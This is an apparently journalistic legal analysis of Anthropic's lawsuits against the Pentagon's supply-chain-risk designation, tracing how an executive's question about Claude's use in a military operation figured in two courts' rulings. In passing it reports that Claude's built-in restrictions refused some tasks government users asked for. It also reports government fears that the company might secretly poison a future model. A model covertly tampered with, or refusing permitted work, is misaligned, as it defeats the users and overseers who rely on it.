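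Anthropic's technical evidence contradicted the last of these assumptions. In his second declaration, on 24 March, Michael no longer claimed that the company might shut Claude off and wrote only about the risk from updated models. In a later filing, government lawyers wrote that whether Anthropic had real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They now worried that the company might "poison" a future version before delivering it.

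This theory is more plausible technically, because Anthropic does train every new version. It also let the government use the comment as a sign that people at Anthropic had moral views about military operations and might train those views into Claude, without having to argue that someone would shut Claude off during a raid. However, the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. A company planning to secretly tamper with a model would also have good reason not to draw attention to its views by questioning an operation in front of the Pentagon's contractor.

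Anthropic's main testimony came from Sarah Heck, its head of policy. She swore that the company had never objected to the government using its tools in an operation, and that it had offered contract language stating that its licence gave it no right "to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making". That offer suggests Anthropic was not seeking the power to approve missions. But the clause covered only "lawful" decisions, so the two sides could still have argued over an operation that Anthropic considered illegal.

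Heck was also the source for Amodei's assurance to the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object. She could testify to the company's position and to what she heard at the meeting with Hegseth. But nothing published suggests she took part in the conversation with the vendor, so her general statement that Anthropic never objected to an operation does not settle what her colleague said in that conversation.

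### The hearing of 30 July

By the summer, both sides were asking Judge Lin to decide the case on the written record. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) contains notes that a journalist posted as he listened to the hearing. They are not a transcript, so the lawyers' exact words may have differed slightly.

Lin asked James Harlow, the Justice Department's lawyer, what "articulable facts" had caused the Pentagon to lose trust in Anthropic. Harlow first cited the company's refusal to permit all lawful uses. He then said that a high-level Anthropic official had questioned the use of a product during a military operation. "Why would you ask the question?" Harlow said.

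Lin asked what the question had been, since the government's papers did not explain it. Harlow replied that the question was not suitable for the public record because it concerned ongoing military operations. He would say only that the official had questioned the "propriety of the use", meaning whether it was right for the military to use Anthropic's technology in the operation. Lin then asked if the record ruled out a more innocent version, in which the official had asked whether using the product in that situation was a good idea. Harlow said that it did.

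It is hard to see how it could have. The record contained Michael's descriptions of the comment but not the comment itself, and he has said publicly that he heard about the question on the Maduro raid from Palantir. The government had not given Lin the official's words, which she would need to tell whether the official was making a moral objection or giving practical advice. Judges can receive sensitive evidence in private, and Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, suggested doing so at the same hearing for information about the government's current use of Claude. The government could have offered to show Lin the question this way, but according to Parloff's notes, Harlow did not.

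Harlow also objected to the question regardless of its wording. He said that "the mere asking of the question" had worried the prime contractor, and that no executive had any business questioning how and why the military used their company's technology. In his view, the question revealed a "corporate moral judgment" that Anthropic might build into a future model.

On this view, a neutral question about whether the military had used Claude would count against Anthropic almost as much as an objection. The same would be true of any supplier that asked only to check whether its customer was following the contract or whether its product had worked. The argument also holds only if an Anthropic official's private opinion of an operation would affect how the company trains Claude. That is possible, since a company's values influence how it trains its models. But Anthropic had been publishing its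 values for years, and the Pentagon could have learned far more about them from Amodei's essays than from a remark to a contractor.

When Lin asked if the refusal and the questioning were the facts the government relied on, Harlow added Michael's concerns about protecting classified details, the company's decision to make the negotiations public, and an internal message hostile to the Pentagon's leaders. Michael's concerns may relate to Anthropic's question about the raid, since he had complained on All-In that the answer was classified. The message was probably one to staff in which Amodei accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying. The press published it on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation. In her order, Lin found no sign that the government had known of it earlier.

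The questioning had come last in Michael's memo, but Harlow listed it second. One reason may be that the government had fewer good arguments left. It no longer relied on the argument about Anthropic shutting Claude off during an operation, and Lin had opened the hearing by saying she found it troubling to punish a contractor for criticising the government in the press. Relying on a private comment to a contractor raised that problem less obviously, but the government would not quote the comment.

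Mongan told Lin to assume the account was correct, but argued that it did not "remotely" show that Anthropic was an adversary. He said that one executive had asked a third party about the use of Claude in "a foreign situation", and that there was no evidence anyone had then tried to interfere with the operation. He added that Anthropic had met Hegseth in person, assured him that it had no interest in interfering, and been willing to put this in the contract. He also argued that a real saboteur would promise the Pentagon anything it wanted and then carry out the sabotage, rather than take a public stand on usage restrictions.

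Mongan had a tactical reason to accept the government's version of what the executive said. Anthropic was asking for summary judgment, which a judge can grant only if there is no genuine dispute over a fact that matters to the outcome. Disputing that version might have given the government a reason to ask for a trial.

His argument about the saboteur is strong, but it mainly addresses the accusation of deliberate, secret sabotage. It does less to address the worry that a company with strong moral views might, openly or by accident, produce a model that refuses certain military tasks. That would be a good reason to test Claude carefully or buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to treat the company as an adversary, as the law Hegseth used requires.

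### Whether the "Operation Incident" was the Maduro exchange

In August, Lin called the executive's comment to the vendor the "Operation Incident". Neither her order nor Parloff's notes on the hearing connect that comment to the question about Maduro, and Michael's memo and declarations, as Lin quotes and summarises them, do not name the operation.

The episode Michael described on All-In is very similar to the one in his declaration. On the podcast, he said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about Claude and that Palantir, alarmed, had told him. He said he feared the software might fail in the next operation. This was on 6 March, four days after he dated the memo and eleven days before he signed the declaration. The declaration also describes an Anthropic executive, the same fear and a vendor of military software, a description Palantir would fit. Michael also said on the podcast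 that Palantir was the prime contractor, and Harlow told Lin that the question had worried the prime contractor.

Axios reported that Hegseth brought up Maduro at the 24 February meeting and that Amodei denied Anthropic had raised concerns. In court, Mongan answered the point about the executive's question by saying that Anthropic had reassured Hegseth in person. Heck's evidence that Amodei had no objection to the use in question comes directly after her account of the February meeting. The simplest explanation is that all three accounts describe the same conversation, in which case the operation was the Maduro raid.

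The government also cited only one such incident. If the Operation Incident were not about the Maduro raid, Anthropic executives would have alarmed the Pentagon with questions about at least two operations. Government lawyers were looking for every reason to distrust the company, and even cited the refusals at a public health agency. They would have had an obvious motive to tell Lin about a second incident, even without naming the operations.

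The timing is the main reason for doubt. By most accounts, the question about Maduro came after the raid, which was over within hours. Yet Harlow spoke of an "ongoing operation", and Michael wrote of a "potential use", as if the military had not yet used Claude. The memo dates the questioning to after the final weeks of negotiations, although Michael also described it as happening "during our negotiations", which would include January.

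Some of this may be loose wording. Michael could have written "potential use" to avoid confirming that the military used Claude in the raid. Harlow may have been thinking of a wider campaign than the few hours in Caracas, or may simply have repeated the memo's reference to active operations. But lawyers usually choose their words carefully in a case like this, so the mismatch deserves some weight.

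Iran is the most obvious alternative. Michael dated the memo on the third day of the fighting there, and readers that week would naturally have connected "active military operations" with the war. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before the government acted on 27 February that Anthropic did not object to the use in question, and the air attack on Iran came a day later. So the executive cannot have been asking about Claude's use in strikes that had already begun. The executive could have asked about preparations for them, which would fit the phrase "potential use" rather well, but no public account describes such a question.

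Harlow's secrecy is a little puzzling if he was talking about Maduro, because Michael had already gone on a popular podcast and described the question about the raid. Little was left to hide, unless the actual question was more detailed or concerned something else. But the Pentagon had declined to confirm Claude's role when the story broke, and a government lawyer may be unwilling to confirm in court what an official has said on a podcast.

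The Operation Incident is probably the Maduro exchange. The similar accounts, the meeting with Hegseth and the lack of a second incident outweigh the awkward timing, but no published evidence proves they are the same. If they are, the government's description became harsher over time. On the podcast in March, Michael said that Anthropic had asked whether the military used Claude, and he said what he thought the question implied. In July, Harlow told a judge that Anthropic had asked whether the use was right.

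## What two courts made of the question

Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had excluded it under two laws, and challenges under each law go to a different court. In August Judge Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic and gave the executive's question very little weight. In September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the Pentagon. By one account, its opinion describes something closer to a contract dispute than a question.

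### The two laws

Both laws let the Pentagon shut a supplier out of certain purchases because of a "supply chain risk", but they define that risk differently.

Congress wrote the older statute, section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010, when it worried that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The Pentagon described the danger in its 2012 instructions as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", according to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The newer statute, section 4713 of Title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and civilian agencies can use it too. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls that act "rarely used".

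| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, plant an unwanted function in it or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a technology product the government buys, plant an unwanted function in it, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| What the Pentagon must do first | Consult its own officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress | Much the same, but also notify the company and let it reply, though the Pentagon can delay the notice in an urgent case |
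| Where Anthropic sued | The district court in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit |

To use section 3252 against Anthropic, the government had to link an American company to the statute's term "adversary". The executive's question was one of the few facts the government had about the company's attitude. Section 4713 covers risk from anyone, so the government had less need to prove hostility under it.

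The choice of law also affected what each court could examine. In San Francisco, Anthropic brought an ordinary civil suit and challenged all of the government's actions, including President Trump's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's post on X. Under the 2018 act, a company petitions the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). That court reviews the agency's exclusion decision, mainly on the agency's own record.

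### An injunction in March and a refusal in April

Lin ruled first, on 26 March. She issued a preliminary injunction, an order that preserves the status quo until the court decides the case. In her opening, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she says the case "touches on an important public debate" and sets out the two sides' positions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

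The injunction blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the formal designation under section 3252. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, but did not ask for an emergency order suspending the injunction.

The designation under the 2018 act was not part of Lin's case and stayed in force. Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend it while the court considered the petition. The company presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It also pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to do so.

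The court refused on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". They did agree to hear the case quickly.

The D.C. Circuit called a refusal by Anthropic "the impetus" for Hegseth's determination, according to the extract from its order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Emil Michael, however, had called the question about the Maduro raid the trigger point.

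### How much weight Lin gave the question

On 27 August Lin gave Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, had punished it without notice or a chance to respond, and had misused section 3252. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and several agencies were not held liable because they had taken no final action against the company.

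Lin found that the government's record on the Operation Incident does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the work, about morality or legality, or about something else. Her finding in effect rejected the government lawyer's claim in July that the record ruled out an innocent version of the comment. She also found that Michael had not identified any step Anthropic took to stop Claude's use, and that nobody disputed Amodei's assurance to the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

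The finding about Amodei helps Anthropic but is narrower than it may look. A fact is undisputed in a case like this if the other side does not contest it, and the government did not contest Amodei's assurance. Anthropic's lawyer had told Lin to assume that the government's account of the comment was correct. Neither side challenged the other's version, so Lin never had to decide what the executive said.

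The comment plays a small part in Lin's legal reasoning as well. For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin relied on Amodei's public writing and interviews and on what Anthropic had told the Pentagon about its restrictions, not on the comment to the vendor. If the Pentagon had punished Anthropic only for that comment, her reasoning about public debate would not have applied as easily.

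The government could still have won this point by proving that it would have done the same without the public criticism. It argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract terms. Lin replied that the government had to show it *would* have acted, not just that it *could* have. She also noted that the Pentagon said in its court papers that it feared Anthropic might tamper with a future model whatever the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms on 27 February.

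Given that concession, the government might have argued that the executive's reported question explained the designation if the refusal alone did not. That would have been difficult to argue, because Michael kept exchanging contract drafts with Amodei for weeks after he apparently heard about the question.

Lin considered the Operation Incident in her free speech analysis only as part of a fallback argument. When the government disciplines an employee or drops a contractor over speech, courts often use a test that is easier for the government to meet, weighing the speech against the government's interest in running its affairs. Lin thought this test did not apply, because a government-wide ban goes far beyond ending a contract. She applied it anyway, in case a higher court disagreed.

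She then listed the reasons the Pentagon gave for losing trust in Anthropic: the company's questioning of the Pentagon's position, its usage limits, the refusals at a public health agency and the Operation Incident. She found that none of this gave the government an "articulable basis" to believe that Anthropic had interfered with operations or planned to. She also found the punishment far too broad for the danger the government described.

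Her point about breadth does not depend on what the executive said. The agency that regulates housing finance announced it was dropping all Anthropic products because of Trump's directive. Even if an Anthropic executive had condemned the Caracas raid, it's hard to see why that would make Claude a danger to housing finance.

Lin discussed the comment most fully in her analysis of section 3252. Michael's memo had argued that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" and therefore met the definition of a supply chain risk. Lin answered that the law is about covert acts and hacks, not openly stated contract positions. In court, the government relied more on the argument that Anthropic's public hostility and its questioning showed it might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin called this an "inferential leap" from "a single incident" in which someone had questioned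 a use of Claude "but took no further action".

She added that a technology supplier does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions" or stubbornly insists on particular terms. If it did, she thought, the law would hardly limit the Pentagon.

She is less precise in this passage than in her statement of facts. She calls the speaker an "employee" here but an "executive" earlier, and she writes that Anthropic "asked questions of DoW" when the comment went to a vendor. Neither wording is a new finding, so neither settles who spoke or to whom.

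Section 3252 deals with risk, so the Pentagon can act before a system is sabotaged, and security officials often have to judge people's intentions from little evidence. That is a reasonable objection to this part of the ruling, but officials still need some reason to connect the evidence to the danger. Someone who doubts that the military should have used Claude in a raid could complain, resign or press the company to leave the contract, and secretly corrupting the next model is among the least likely responses.

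### Who assessed the risk

Lin's findings on procedure also bear on the question. Under the Pentagon's regulations, the under secretary for intelligence must write the risk assessment before a designation under section 3252, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote this one. He said that his office had taken over such work for AI after a reorganisation, but Lin found that nobody had changed the regulation.

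Michael was also the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, and by his own account Palantir reported the Maduro question to him. So he decided how much to make of a second-hand report about a company he was arguing with over a contract. Someone from the intelligence office might have reached the same conclusion, but would have had more reason to ask what words the executive had used.

Anthropic had little chance to supply them. Lin found that the company learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit. Hegseth had raised Maduro with Amodei on 24 February, according to Axios, so Anthropic knew that the subject had annoyed the Pentagon, but not that the question would appear in a memo as evidence of a national security threat. Lin was mainly concerned that, without earlier notice, Anthropic could not correct the Pentagon's mistake about its access to deployed models. Notice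 would also have let the company correct any misunderstanding about the question.

She also thought that the government had acted as if it trusted Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed officials at several agencies, and Amodei and senior White House staff discussed working together. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would deploy a model from a company it suspected of wanting to sabotage its software.

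One possible explanation is that an agency can use a model to look for software flaws without relying on it in battle. That would explain some caution about using Claude in operations, but it does not fit well with calling the company an adversary.

### What the D.C. Circuit made of it

The appeals court heard the other case on 19 May. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the law required Hegseth to look for a milder measure than a label normally reserved for companies from hostile countries, and that the Pentagon could simply stop buying a model that did not suit it. The judges seemed skeptical, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

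*US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reconsidered the designation in early June and upheld it. Anthropic complained that the government should have told it sooner. Later that month the court combined a second petition from the company with the first and ordered more written argument.

On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic on both petitions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Katsas began by saying that the Pentagon acted after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. He wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that the continued integration of Claude into its systems posed a risk the law covers.

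The appeals court judges wrote in their opinion that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred Claude's use in "an ongoing overseas military operation", according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court did not name the operation, as with the Operation Incident in Lin's case, but the two are probably the same episode.

Stanciuc's sentence is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's account. Michael wrote in a March memo that the use Anthropic had questioned was "clearly permitted" under the existing contract. A dispute over whether the contract barred that use would require one side to claim that it did. The Pentagon did not claim this, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. If there was a dispute, the executive who spoke to the vendor is the most likely person to have started it.

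The accounts would still be compatible if the executive suggested to Palantir that the use broke the contract, the Pentagon insisted that it did not, and Amodei then settled the matter by saying that Anthropic did not object. That would have been a real but short disagreement that ended the way the Pentagon wanted. It would also contradict Anthropic's public denials, which made an exception only for technical discussions.

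But the sentence is weak evidence that this happened. Stanciuc was summarising a long opinion on the day it came out, and "dispute" may be stronger or weaker than what the judges meant. Michael had also linked the question to the contract earlier, when he said on All-In that Anthropic had implied a possible breach of its terms of service. A court reviewing an agency's decision checks whether the agency had adequate support for it and often retells the background from the agency's papers, without investigating events itself. So the opinion is not a second, independent source.

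Stanciuc's summary puts a more important point directly before the dispute. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for. Together, the restrictions and the dispute support a simpler argument than the one about sabotage. A supplier that decides what its model will refuse, and that may disagree with the military about what the contract allows, could deliver a model that refuses something the military needs, even if nobody at Anthropic is hostile or dishonest.

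This is a better argument than the one Lin rejected, but the question adds little to it, because the Pentagon already knew that Claude could refuse tasks and that Anthropic wanted limits in the contract.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI. It found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. In its view, the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

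### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority about the scope of the law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the act's definition of a supply chain risk. That was the majority's position, so the summary almost certainly omits the word "not". If so, she thought Congress had not written the law for a company in Anthropic's position.

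If so, her view of the 2018 act was close to Lin's view of section 3252. That reading would also make the executive's question largely irrelevant, unless the question pointed to the kind of tampering the law describes.

Henderson had also sat on the panel that refused to suspend the designation in April, and that order was issued in the name of all three judges. This is a good reason not to treat the April order as an early verdict. A judge can think a company will probably survive a few months of lost business and still decide later that the government broke the law.

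Some outside critics made a similar complaint about the majority's reading. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, wrote that the court had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words suggested that it had other threats in mind. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. CCIA had supported Anthropic in the case, so its concern is not surprising, but its members sell to the government and have a practical interest in knowing what might get them excluded.

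### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference between the two courts. Lin asked whether the government had shown a risk that an adversary would subvert a military system. The D.C. Circuit applied a law that refers to any person and to manipulation. If that law covers a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks, the government does not need to prove bad intentions, and an executive's tone of voice matters much less than it did before Lin in San Francisco, where the government used it as a sign of hostility.

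The courts were also judging different actions. Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, which the government admitted no law supported. Both came with insults from the president and the secretary. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is much easier to defend as a choice about what to buy. Even Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

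This helps explain why the two courts reached opposite conclusions about motive. Lin relied heavily on the posts of 27 February and concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. The majority in Washington thought the government was acting as a customer that could not get a term it considered essential. Both motives could have been present. The contract dispute may have led the Pentagon to drop Anthropic, and anger at the company's public stand may have made the punishment broader.

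The judges differed over deference too. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference on national security, but wrote that even the greatest deference could not save a designation with no articulable basis. The D.C. Circuit had been reluctant since April to interfere with how the Pentagon obtains technology in wartime, and its final ruling left the weighing of risks to the president and Hegseth. A judge who defers in this way is less likely to ask what an executive said to a contractor, because the Pentagon's reading of the remarks may be enough.

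The two courts' records differed in at least one important way. Lin was judging what the government did in February and March, and she found a four-page memo written after Hegseth had announced the result. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, the Pentagon had reconsidered its decision under the 2018 act and confirmed it. That June review probably made it easier for the majority to say that Anthropic had received a fair chance to respond, though it does not show that the first review was careful.

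The timing of the notice is still awkward. On 18 August the D.C. Circuit decided in *Hesai* that the government should have given a company notice and a chance to answer before putting it on a list of "Chinese military companies". Nine days later, Lin relied on that decision when she found that Anthropic deserved the same. The 2018 act gives the Pentagon an extra argument, because it lets the department act before giving notice in an urgent case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, describes the September ruling as approving an immediate exclusion on urgent national security grounds. That urgency is hard to reconcile with Michael's email of 4 March telling Amodei that they were very close to a deal.

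### Where the two cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the majority had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive". The company also argued that he had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Lin's. The last point is probably the weakest, since an appeals court in Washington does not have to follow a trial judge in California.

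The petition was still undecided in late November. Morse expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a reasonable guess, but three cases are few, and full appeals courts turn down most such requests. If the court agrees, it will ordinarily set aside the September judgment while it rehears the case.

In San Francisco, Lin's August ruling set aside the designation under section 3252 and provided for a permanent injunction, with the details to follow in a separate order. She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause, noting that the government had complied with the March injunction for five months without identifying any harm. The government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. An appeal against the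 August ruling would also go to the Ninth Circuit, which would be free to disagree with the D.C. Circuit. The November entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the D.C. case as ongoing and records no settlement.

For now, the 2018 act lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. The Pentagon cannot rely on the section 3252 designation, and the other agencies that Lin ruled against cannot enforce Trump's ban. Further appeals could change any of this without revealing what the executive asked, because appeals courts normally work from the existing record and the government chose not to put the question on the public record.
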